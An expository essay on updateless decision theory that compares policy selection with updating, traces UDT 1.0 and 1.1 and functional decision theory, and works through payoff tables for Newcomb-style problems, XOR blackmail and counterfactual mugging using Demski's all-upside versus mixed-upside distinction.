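# Policy selection in updateless decision theory, and the cases where one possible self pays for another

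## What does it mean to choose a policy rather than an action?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a complete plan for responding to whatever it might observe, then carries it out. The agent judges the plan by the probabilities it held before observing anything. Most work in decision theory, the study of what an agent should do given its beliefs and preferences, instead assumes that the agent observes first, revises its beliefs, and then picks the best action. The two procedures lead to the same behaviour in everyday situations, but they can lead to different behaviour when other people or machines predict the agent, copy it, or reward it in one situation for what it would have done in another.

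A woman is deciding in the morning whether to carry an umbrella. She starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each way the day might go, or *world*. She then makes an *observation*, such as that the sky is grey, and *updates* by dropping the worlds it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. Carrying the umbrella is an *action*. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how much she values it, and an action's *expected utility* is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities. An *updateful* agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its updated probabilities.

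A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella if the sky is grey, but not if it is clear" is a policy, and so is "never take an umbrella". A policy is like a lookup table that lists one action for each observation.

### The rule

An agent that practises *policy selection* gives every policy p a score:

EU(p) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, p)

The sum runs over all worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, p) is the utility the agent gets in w if p is its policy. The agent finds the policy with the highest score, checks which observation it has made, and takes the action in that row of the table.

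The agent uses its observation only at the last step, to find which row of the completed table to read. "Updateless" means only that the agent scores policies using every world it considered possible beforehand, including those the observation later rules out. The agent still responds to evidence, since a good policy usually has different actions in different rows.

U(w, p) also takes the whole policy as an argument, rather than a single action, so the agent's payoff in a world can depend on a row of the policy that it never uses there.

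An agent can have a policy without being updateless. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define a policy as a function from the history so far to the next action, and every agent they describe has one. They examine the two main rival theories of choice. In causal decision theory, the agent counts only what its choice brings about; in evidential decision theory, it also treats its choice as evidence about the world. The evidential theory has two natural versions when decisions come in sequence, because the agent can draw its evidence from its next action alone or from its entire policy. In both versions, and in the single causal one, the agent still updates, because it estimates future reward from the history it has already seen.

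### When the two methods agree

Suppose that two conditions hold. First, the observation the agent makes in a world w is some fixed o(w), whatever its policy. Second, the payoff in w depends on the policy only through the action the agent takes there, so that U(w, p) = u(w, p(o(w))) for some function u. Now group the worlds by the observation they contain:

EU(p) = Σ_o [ Σ_(w with o(w) = o) P(w) · u(w, p(o)) ]

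The bracket for a given observation o depends on only one row of the table, p(o). The agent can fill in that row without affecting any other bracket, so it gets the highest total by making each bracket as large as it can.

An updateful agent that has seen o does nearly the same sum. It replaces P(w) with P(w)/P(o) in the worlds that contain o and with zero elsewhere, and it looks for the action a with the largest value of Σ P(w)/P(o) · u(w, a). This is the bracket divided by P(o). The divisor is positive and the same for every action, so it cannot change which action comes out on top. The best policy therefore has the updateful choice in every row. (Ties aside, that is, and apart from observations with prior probability zero, where the updateful agent cannot do the division and where any entry scores equally well.)

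Put numbers on the umbrella. Let the prior be 30% for a grey morning followed by rain, 20% for grey and dry, 10% for clear and then rain, and 40% for clear and dry. A day with the umbrella is worth 7 whatever the weather. A day without it is worth 10 if dry and 0 if wet. After a grey sky the chance of rain is 60%, so the umbrella is worth 7 and leaving it is worth 4. After a clear sky the chance of rain is 20%, and leaving it wins by 8 to 7. The updateful agent carries the umbrella on grey mornings only. Scoring whole policies by the prior gives this:

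| Policy | From grey mornings | From clear mornings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Never carry it | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Carry it only if grey | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Carry it only if clear | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The winner is the same because each total in the table is the sum of a part for grey mornings and a part for clear mornings, and changing the plan for one kind of morning doesn't change the part for the other.

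So policy selection and updating can disagree only where at least one of the two conditions fails. The second condition fails when there is *cross-branch dependence*, where the payoff in one possible situation depends on what the agent would do in another. For example, a neighbour who knows the woman's habits well might give her a present worth 4 on clear mornings if she is the sort of person who goes without an umbrella on grey ones. "Never carry it" then scores 8, ahead of the previous best policy at 7.5. If she updates on the grey sky, she will still carry the umbrella, because the present comes only on clear mornings, which she has just ruled out.

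The first condition fails when the policy affects what the agent observes. Suppose a host sends invitations only to people who would accept them. Whether a guest receives one then depends on her policy's entry in the row "invitation received", and she will miss this effect if she takes the invitation's arrival as given. An ordinary planner who works backwards from the last decision can still handle cases where an earlier action changes a later observation, such as opening the curtains and then seeing what is outside.

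Where the methods disagree, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that policy selection has the advantage. "Do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a policy, so an agent choosing among all policies can always fall back on it. An updateful agent cannot choose a policy that requires anything else. The argument is sound, but the advantage is in the score under the prior. It does not guarantee that each *possible self*, meaning the agent as it would be after a given observation, does better.

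### From UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1

The idea of choosing policies is older than UDT. Soares and Fallenstein trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and to a 2004 paper in which Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem. UDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, the first step was *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on 19 March 2009. It described a bet in which the agent pays if a coin lands one way so that it would have won had the coin landed the other way. On 13 August, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) set out a general method that covers such cases and was later named "updateless".

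Dai framed the question for a computer program with source code S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, or a range of candidate programs, that runs S as a subroutine. The consequences of returning Y are how the world programs would run if S returned Y on input X. Anything that computes the same function as S must give the same answer, so these consequences include the behaviour of copies and accurate predictors. The agent cannot be certain of the consequences, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that gives their probabilities, and left how to build one as an open problem.

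McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, later wrote the method down compactly. Let E stand for one way in which all the world programs might run, and M for the mathematical intuition. In this first version, now usually called UDT 1.0, the agent receives X and returns the output Y that maximises

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

The agent never updates as a separate step. If a world program never runs S on input X and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return for X, it adds the same amount to the score of every output, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

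In one of Dai's examples, the method gives the same probabilities as ordinary Bayesian reasoning. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best rule is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, then 3/8 if the second was too. The agreement with Bayesian reasoning follows from the proof, whose two conditions hold here because no prediction affects which balls are drawn and each prediction is scored separately.

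In February 2010 Dai reported a flaw in UDT. He had described it as finding the best overall mapping from inputs to outputs, but its definition had the agent look for the best output for the one input it had received. He had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best mapping, and he found a case in which it might not.

An honest and reliable being tells you that it has just copied you and has given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Your number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose alike, neither gets anything. There are four deterministic policies:

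| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

To score option A, the copy that sees 1 and reasons by UDT 1.0 needs a view about what its choosing A on input 1 implies for the output on input 2. Suppose it concludes that the other copy would also choose A. By symmetry, choosing B would mean that the other copy chooses B, so both options score zero. Suppose instead it concludes that the other copy would do the opposite. Then both options score $10, and it breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as taking the first option alphabetically, and chooses A. The copy that sees 2 reasons the same way, uses the same rule and also chooses A. Both get nothing, although each expected $10.

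UDT 1.0 can still succeed here if the agent's mathematical intuition happens to assign a high probability to "A on input 1, B on input 2", because each copy would then find it best to take its action in that pair. But the coordination would come from the intuition, and nothing in the decision rule guarantees that an agent will have such an intuition.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, is policy selection. In McAllister's notation the agent scores each whole mapping f from inputs to outputs,

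EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

and only after finding the best one, f*, does it turn to its input X and return f*(X). The two copies carry out exactly the same calculation, because neither has used its number yet. They still face a tie, now between the two policies that pay, and a fixed habit settles it the same way for both: say, A on 1 and B on 2. Then each reads off its own row and they collect $10 apiece. The habit that ruined UDT 1.0 is harmless here because the agent applies it before the copies have anything to tell them apart.

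The difficulty can arise even when there is no tie to break. In one case, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and invites it to ask for $10 or $20. The agent gets what it asks for only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way, which the experimenter checks by simulation. The best policy is to ask for $20 either way. But suppose a UDT 1.0 agent sees heads, is confident that it would ask for $10 on tails, and believes that its answer on heads doesn't affect this. Asking for $20 would then get it nothing, so it asks for $10. It reasons the same way on tails. An agent that considers one row of its policy at a time may never discover that changing both rows would double its payoff, because changing either row alone makes the payoff worse.

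### Functional decision theory and the dispute over the revision

The closest relative of UDT is functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) presented in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to the causal and evidential theories. They count Dai's work among its forerunners. An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. When it imagines choosing differently, it imagines a corresponding change in everything that depends on the function, including the predictions of anyone who has modelled it accurately. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that it therefore acts as it would have committed itself to act if it had had the chance beforehand.

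Their formula for expected utility, however, compares actions:

EU(a) = Σ_j P(a ↪ o_j; x) · U(o_j)

Here x is the record of observations, the o_j are the possible outcomes, and the hooked arrow means "if the agent were to do a, then o_j would follow". Read literally, this formula puts FDT closer to UDT 1.0 than to UDT 1.1. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent goes through policies rather than actions, and that this matters in certain dilemmas with several agents but makes no difference in their paper.

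Critics objected to the restriction to several agents. Suppose a single agent wakes in a room that is either red or blue and presses one of two buttons. A predictor works out which button the agent would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and pays $100 if the two buttons differ. Nobody else makes a choice, but the payoff table has the same form as in the case of the two copies. The coin case above raises the same objection. A defender can answer that the predictor's model of the agent is in effect a second instance of it, so the problem involves several agents after all. The footnote's claim can then be kept in a weaker form, in which the revision matters only for problems that can be redescribed as several instances of the agent having to settle on a joint plan before any of them makes an observation. This seems defensible, though it gives up the plain meaning of "multi-agent".

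Whether an agent needs to choose a whole policy at once depends on whether the policy's score is a sum of terms that each depend on only one row of the table. If it is, an agent can fill in the rows separately and still reach the best policy, provided it correctly works out what each entry would lead to and judges it by the prior. UDT 1.0 then does as well as UDT 1.1. Nesov's coin bet is such a case, since only the row "asked to pay" affects the money. An updateful agent still goes wrong there by the standard of the prior, because that row affects a world the agent has ruled out. The revision in UDT 1.1 becomes necessary when the value of one entry depends on another, as with the numbered copies and the painted rooms. Much of what people credit to policy selection therefore comes from not updating, and a good deal of the argument over the footnote comes from confusing the two.

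Neither version of UDT tells the agent how to calculate the consequences of a policy, which Soares and Fallenstein treat as a separate problem. They show that a causal decision theorist who switched to choosing policies would still give in to a blackmailer who had read her source code before she began to deliberate, because she would regard the blackmailer's forecast as beyond her influence. The agent also needs an account of what would be true if its algorithm returned something that, as a matter of logic, it does not return, and they report that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

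### The cost of choosing whole policies

With k actions and n possible observations, there are kⁿ deterministic policies. An updateful agent with two actions compares two expected utilities after making its observation. An agent that selects policies must score 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates if it has the same two actions and 20 possible observations. The number is far larger with Dai's inputs, because each input contains everything the agent remembers. Ten yes-or-no readings allow 1,024 different inputs, and with two actions for each input, the number of policies is 309 digits long. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, counts it among the theory's real difficulties that deciding on a whole policy is much harder than deciding on one action.

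Dai described a search through every option only to keep the exposition simple, and an agent need not work that way. The proof of agreement shows where the agent can save effort. If 17 of the 20 observations meet both conditions, the agent can choose between the two options for each one separately, and search jointly through only the eight ways of filling in the other three rows. This takes 42 evaluations instead of more than a million. But the agent must first know which rows affect one another, and finding that out also takes calculation. An agent with limited time therefore has to decide how much to work out before it commits to any policy.

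## In which problems does every possible self gain?

*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short 2018 post by Demski, distinguishes problems by whether the best policy leaves any possible self worse off than updating would. In *all-upside* cases, no possible self is worse off, and an agent that decides as it would have decided long ago does better "in the very situation you find yourself in". Demski's example is Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what its predictor has concluded. In *mixed-upside* cases, the gain goes to other possible selves, whose situations the deciding agent has ruled out. His example is counterfactual mugging, Nesov's coin bet.

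Demski suspected that an agent might need separate methods for all-upside and mixed-upside cases. In an all-upside case, the agent only has to recognise the better strategy, and he thought a method for such cases could have good general guarantees. A mixed-upside case involves a trade-off, and he expected any method for it to be messier and have weaker guarantees. He cited asymptotic decision theory as a proposal that handled only all-upside cases, but he doubted that any natural theory would handle only mixed ones. Policy selection covers both. When a reader later asked whether he had taken the idea further, he replied that he still thought in these terms but that the distinction had not yet brought him any significant benefit.

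### Comparing payoffs state by state

Demski described the distinction in words but did not define it formally. The formal definition below is a reconstruction, and he might not accept everything that follows from it.

Start with the facts that the agent's policy cannot change, such as how a coin lands or whether a house has termites. A full specification of these facts is a *state*. The agent's observations often don't belong in it, because a predictor can show different things to agents with different policies. Next, find the policy b that an updateful agent would follow. Its payoffs are the *updateful baseline*. For any other policy p, the gain in state s is

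G(s) = U(s, p) − U(s, b)

The policy p is all-upside relative to b if G(s) is never negative and is positive in at least one state. It is mixed-upside if it has higher expected utility than b under the prior but G(s) is negative in at least one state.

The overall advantage of p is the sum of P(s) · G(s) over all states. If no G(s) is negative, the sum cannot be negative whatever the probabilities, and it is positive if any state with a gain has a nonzero probability. If G(s) is negative in even one state, someone who is nearly certain of that state will find p worse than b. So people with different priors can all prefer an all-upside policy to the baseline, provided they agree about the states and the payoffs. In a mixed-upside case their preference depends on their priors, which is why Demski called the claim of higher expected value there "quite subjective".

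### Two transparent boxes and a ride out of the desert

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969, an agent chooses between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking only box B. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The agent cannot see into box B in the standard version. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss *transparent Newcomb*, a version by Gary Drescher in which the agent can see into box B, and the predictor fills it only if it expects the agent to take only box B after seeing that both boxes are full.

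If the predictor never errs, the policy alone determines what is in box B. Nothing else varies, so there is only one state. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing them full finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000, while an agent that would leave box A behind finds both full and leaves with $1,000,000.

Both of the main updateful theories lead to the $1,000 baseline. A causal decision theorist who sees two full boxes compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B in the standard version, because doing so is evidence that it contains $1,000,000. Once she can see the money, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so she takes both boxes too. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that she would pay for a blindfold. At these stakes, and with a perfect predictor, the blindfold would be worth up to $999,000 to her.

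*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers it a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the bargain but can tell whether the agent is lying about paying. Death is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an updateful agent of either kind refuses to pay because it sees nothing to gain. If it knows this about itself, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it behind. The baseline is therefore −$1,000,000, while an agent that pays gets −$1,000.

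The hitchhiker's payoffs match those of transparent Newcomb if $1,001,000 is added to each. The agent then gets $1,000,000 for riding and paying, $1,000 for staying in the desert, and $1,001,000 for riding without paying, which never happens because the driver is infallible. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since the Newcomb story emphasizes money left in a box and the hitchhiker story emphasizes a death and a broken promise. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust, which weakens the appeal to intuition on both sides.

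A causal decision theorist can object to the way the test sets up the states. The predictor has gone by the time she chooses, and she counts the contents of box B among the facts she cannot change. That gives two states, full and empty, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in each. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that what is held fixed when considering a different choice varies from theory to theory. Whether one option beats another in every state therefore depends on the theory, so such comparisons cannot decide between theories.

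The reply also limits what the state-by-state test can prove. The test judges policies from the point of view of someone choosing before the prediction, and a causal theorist standing in front of the boxes has no reason to accept that point of view. She agrees that people who predictably leave box A behind go home with more, and she would have accepted a binding commitment to do so if someone had offered her one before the prediction. But she denies that this makes it rational to leave $1,000 behind now.

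### A letter about termites

The choice of updateful theory for the baseline made no difference in those two problems, but it does in *XOR blackmail*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay it $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or she would pay. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".) The letter explains these rules.

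Her policy doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so there are two states to compare. In an infested house, she loses $1,000,000 under either policy. In a sound house, she gets the letter and loses $1,000 if her policy is to pay. If her policy is to refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, so she loses nothing in a sound house.

An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter pays, because paying would assure her that the house is sound, while refusing would assure her that it isn't. Compared with a policy of paying, a policy of refusing gains $1,000 if the house is sound and changes nothing if it has termites, so it leaves no possible self worse off. With a 10% chance of termites, it is worth $900 on average. In *termite dilemma*, a short account of the problem, Yudkowsky describes how the predictor can exploit people who pay by finding those with sound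 houses and $1,000 to spare, and writing to them. People who refuse receive the letter only when their houses have termites.

A causal decision theorist also refuses, since paying doesn't remove termites. If her policy is the baseline, the updateless policy matches it, so the gain is zero in both states and the problem is neither all-upside nor mixed-upside. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the simplest form of the causal argument, which is that paying makes the homeowner worse off whether or not there are termites. They hold the letter fixed, so in their calculation paying costs $1,000 in either state. In a comparison of whole policies, paying costs $1,000 only in the sound state, because a homeowner who would pay never gets a letter when the house is infested. Both calculations favour refusing. Demski also favours refusing in an earlier post, *Policy Selection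 Solves Most Problems*, where he points out that the policy determines when the letter comes but doesn't change the probability of disaster.

### Paying whichever way the coin lands

Chris Leong and Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, independently devised a problem that separates the two updateful theories in the opposite way. Leong posted it in December 2019 as the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after the other result.

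An agent that pays either way always ends up with $9,900, while one that never pays always ends up with nothing. In this problem the agent observes the state directly, so there is one possible self for each state, and both gain $9,900.

The zero baseline comes from causal decision theory. A causal agent that has seen heads takes the prediction about tails as given, so it refuses to pay the $100. An evidential agent may well pay, because after seeing heads it can treat its own payment as evidence that it would also have paid after tails. If paying raises the probability of this by more than one percentage point, the expected reward rises by more than $100 and the payment is worthwhile. An evidential agent that sees its two answers as closely linked therefore collects the $9,900 while still updating.

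These are the payoffs in the four problems when the predictor is perfect and the baseline comes from a theory that does worse than policy selection:

| Problem | State | Selected policy | Updateful baseline | Gain | Theory behind the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | Only one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | Causal or evidential |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Only one | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | $999,000 | Causal or evidential |
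| XOR blackmail | Termites | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | $0 | Evidential |
| XOR blackmail | No termites | $0 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | Evidential |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Heads | $9,900 | $0 | $9,900 | Causal |
| Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma | Tails | $9,900 | $0 | $9,900 | Causal |

People who defend updateless choice value the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma because it seems to refute the natural principle that an agent should ignore any possibility it knows to be false. An agent that applies the principle after heads ignores what it would have done after tails, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. But an evidential agent that has seen heads can have a selfish reason to pay. It wants the $10,000 for itself and believes that its answer and the predictor's forecast are correlated, so it doesn't need to care about a self that saw tails. Someone can therefore consistently pay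 here and refuse in counterfactual mugging, where the self who pays gets nothing back.

This defence can be challenged by making the two outcomes less alike. If the price after tails is $200 instead of $100, an agent that pays either way gets $9,900 after heads and $9,800 after tails, so both selves still gain. But the agent can no longer infer from symmetry alone that it would answer both requests in the same way. To get the money reliably, it has to consider its two answers together, as a policy. This objection is fair against an agent that relies only on symmetry, but an agent that understands its own reasoning better could still predict that it would pay $200 for $10,000.

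In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong later replaced the reward with a threat. After the toss, the predictor writes down what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the arrangement and asks for $1. If it predicted a refusal, it does $1,000,000 of damage to the agent. Always paying costs $1 whichever way the coin lands, and never paying costs $1,000,000, so both selves gain $999,999 from a policy of always paying.

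One commenter still refused, arguing that the coin had landed only one way and the self in the other outcome did not exist. Another answered that someone who reasons like this would have refused after the other result too, so the envelope would hold a correct prediction of refusal and the damage would happen in the real world. This seems right, because the prediction is an ordinary fact about the agent, written on a real piece of paper, even though it concerns a situation that never arises. Another worry in the comments was that an agent might have good reason to resist threats while accepting rewards, to discourage further threats. Leong dealt with this by stipulating that nobody would ever find out and that the predictor would never do it again.

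### All-upside compared with what?

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma has four policies, and the comparison so far has used only two:

| Policy | After heads | After tails | Average with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The self who sees tails does best if the agent pays only after heads, because that self then gets the reward without paying. Compared with this policy, always paying gives the heads self $10,000 more and the tails self $100 less. Always paying is therefore all-upside relative to never paying, but mixed-upside relative to paying only after heads. Similarly, two players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each would do better still by defecting against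 a cooperator.

The coin's bias also affects which policy is best. Always paying beats never paying whatever the bias, as any all-upside policy must, but it isn't always the best of the four. If t is the probability of tails, paying only after heads has an expected value of −$100 · (1 − t) + $10,000 · t, which is more than $9,900 once t is above roughly 99.01%. An agent that selects policies by such a prior will choose to pay only after heads. If the coin does land heads, the agent will hand over $100 and get nothing, while an agent that never pays would have kept its money. Policy selection then produces a mixed-upside result in a problem that people use to illustrate the all-upside kind. So the label describes a policy relative to a baseline, and it describes a problem only once the prior has settled which policy the agent will choose.

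### Which self gets the money?

In a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev objected to the claim that in all-upside cases the gains go to the agent making the decision. He thought they go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. On his account, the two kinds differ in whether the deciding self's situation exists regardless of what it chooses. In counterfactual mugging, the self asked for money exists whether it pays or not. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a different choice can eliminate the situation in which the agent is choosing.

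Transparent Newcomb shows what he had in mind. An agent sees two full boxes. If it were disposed to take both, the predictor would have left box B empty. The baseline's $1,000 goes to a self who sees box B empty, and the $1,000,000 goes to a self who sees it full. Strictly speaking, these are different possible selves, and neither gets richer. The reconstruction avoids this difficulty by comparing only what the agent takes home in each state, whatever it may have seen there.

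Demski accepted the description but drew the distinction differently. If choosing a policy means eliminating some possible worlds, he wrote, then an all-upside choice eliminates them in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside choice is a gamble. This mattered to him because he was considering agents that are uncertain about mathematics as well as about coins. Such an agent's "real" prior is hard to identify, so he gave more weight to choices that remain good however the probabilities shift. He also conceded that his distinction and Slepnev's might not always coincide.

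Slepnev's and Demski's criteria give different results for the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a problem Slepnev helped to invent. Slepnev's criterion groups it with counterfactual mugging, because in both problems the self who has seen heads exists whether it pays or refuses. Demski's criterion separates the two, because in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma always paying is better than never paying, whatever one believes about the coin.

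XOR blackmail is a problem for Demski's original wording. Under a policy of refusing, everyone who reads the letter has termites and loses $1,000,000, as they would under a policy of paying. Owners of sound houses save $1,000, but they never get a letter and so never have to decide. The self who reads the letter and refuses therefore gains nothing "in the very situation" it is in. The reconstruction counts the problem as all-upside because no state loses and one gains. Read literally, Demski's wording would exclude it, along with most other cases where a firm policy works by preventing the decision from arising.

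Neither version will satisfy a critic who judges a choice by the situation the agent is actually in. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls the theory's advice to leave the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb "insane", along with its advice on blackmail. A critic who starts from the two full boxes sees $1,000 that the agent could have taken. Learning that the policy wins in every state won't change the critic's mind, because the critic has already rejected the list of states.

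### Predictors that make mistakes

The predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is right only 99% of the time. In their model, whether it gets the agent right is a matter of chance that the agent's choice does not affect, and so it qualifies as part of the state. Suppose that the agent takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, as it should. The payoffs are then:

| State | Probability | Leave box A if both are full | Always take both | Gain |
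|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor is right | 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Predictor is wrong | 1% | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Expected value | | $990,010 | $11,000 | $979,010 |

In the second state, the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves box B empty. An agent that would have taken both benefits from the opposite mistake and gets both prizes. One-boxing loses $1,000,000 there, so the case is mixed-upside, even though the policy is worth about 90 times as much as the baseline on average. The hitchhiker case has the same difference in expected value, $979,010. With a driver who is right 99% of the time, being willing to pay has an expected value of −$10,990, and refusing has one of −$990,000. But one honest traveller in a hundred dies in the desert, in a state where a liar would have got a free ride.

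Someone who finds it odd to call this a mixed case can refuse to split the states. If "the agent meets a predictor that is right 99% of the time" is a single state, one-boxing averages $990,010 and two-boxing averages $11,000, so one-boxing is all-upside again. But these averages come from the prior, and with enough averaging any policy that wins under the prior becomes all-upside. Even paying in counterfactual mugging does, if "someone tosses a fair coin" counts as one state. If the states are instead split as finely as possible, hardly any problem with a realistic predictor remains all-upside.

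How much one-boxing can lose also depends on how the predictor errs. Suppose that it reads the agent perfectly 98% of the time, fills box B regardless of the agent 1% of the time, and leaves it empty regardless 1% of the time. It is still right 99% of the time, so one-boxing is still worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. But one-boxing now earns $999,000 more than two-boxing when the predictor reads the agent, $1,000 less when box B is full regardless, and the same when it is empty regardless. The worst loss has shrunk from $1,000,000 to $1,000, although the probabilities and payoffs that enter the agent's decision are unchanged. An agent that knows only the predictor's success rate and the prizes can therefore work out which policy is best, but not how much that policy loses in any state.

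A possible compromise is to merge only the states that the agent cannot tell apart when it decides. In this last version, a one-boxer who sees two full boxes doesn't know whether the predictor has read it or has filled box B regardless. One-boxing brings an average of $1,000,000 over those two possibilities, against about $11,100 for always taking both boxes, so the case becomes all-upside. Counterfactual mugging stays mixed, as it should, because the self who pays knows how the coin landed. But the version in the table also stays mixed, because a one-boxer who finds box B empty can infer that the predictor was wrong. The rule matches intuition better than the two extremes, but it still gives different answers for predictors with the same record.

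Mixed-upside policies also differ greatly in how favorable the prior must be for them to be the better choice. One-boxing in transparent Newcomb remains the better policy until the predictor errs almost half the time. Refusing to pay requires far more accurate prediction in a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish a damaging secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim sends $1,000. The secret would hurt the blackmailer as well, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential agents both pay once the program is running, so they lose $1,000 every time. If her predictions are perfect, an agent that refuses is never blackmailed, and refusal is all-upside. If there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusal costs $900 on average.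 It is still the better policy, but when she is wrong the agent loses $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Once the chance of error exceeds 0.1%, an agent that selects policies will pay.

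## What happens when one possible self pays for another?

If the predictor never errs, leaving box A behind in transparent Newcomb makes no possible self worse off, but in counterfactual mugging one possible self still loses money, because the bargain requires that self to pay.

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first learns of this arrangement after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

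Nesov excluded the usual reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect, and it didn't know about the bet in advance. If it had, it could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, and paying $100 would have been cheaper. Nesov also made the coin deterministic. Even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, the coin lands tails in nearly all worlds, so the agent can't assume that another self is collecting the $10,000.

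| State | Probability | Pay when asked | Refuse | Gain from paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Tails | 50% | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Expected value | | $4,950 | $0 | $4,950 |

Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, so the updateful baseline is zero after either heads or tails. The evidential theorist refuses because she knows that the coin landed tails. She might regard her payment as evidence that Omega would have rewarded her after heads, but not as evidence that she gains anything in the world she is in.

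The problem may be slightly older than Nesov's post. According to a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007 that someone named Korff had come up with the same idea.

Another commenter suggested a version without a superhuman predictor. A company has two lottery tickets left, at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it, and one reader thought that you plainly owed him the money. Others pointed out that, unlike in Nesov's case, you will see Bob again and may want more favours from him, which gives you another reason to repay him. They also found it unclear whether he would have kept a winning ticket from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one. If he would have handed over the prize regardless, the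 case has no cross-branch dependence, because your willingness to repay him doesn't affect what you get if the ticket wins.

### Adding up gains and losses

The policy's entry in the row "asked for $100" determines both whether the agent loses $100 after tails and whether it receives $10,000 after heads. An agent that selects policies weights these two payoffs by their prior probabilities and adds them. The total for paying is $4,950, so the agent pays. It needs no extra rule about generosity or fairness between its possible selves, because a loss lowers the total by the same amount whichever self bears it, including the one making the decision.

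By the same arithmetic, the agent would pay $9,000 after tails to receive $10,000 after heads, for an average gain of $500. It might be more cautious if an extra dollar matters less to it as it gets richer. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, for example, it pays the $100 if it starts with more than about $101, but it pays $9,000 only if it starts with more than $90,000. This caution depends on the size of the loss, so the agent would be just as cautious if the loss fell on the heads self instead.

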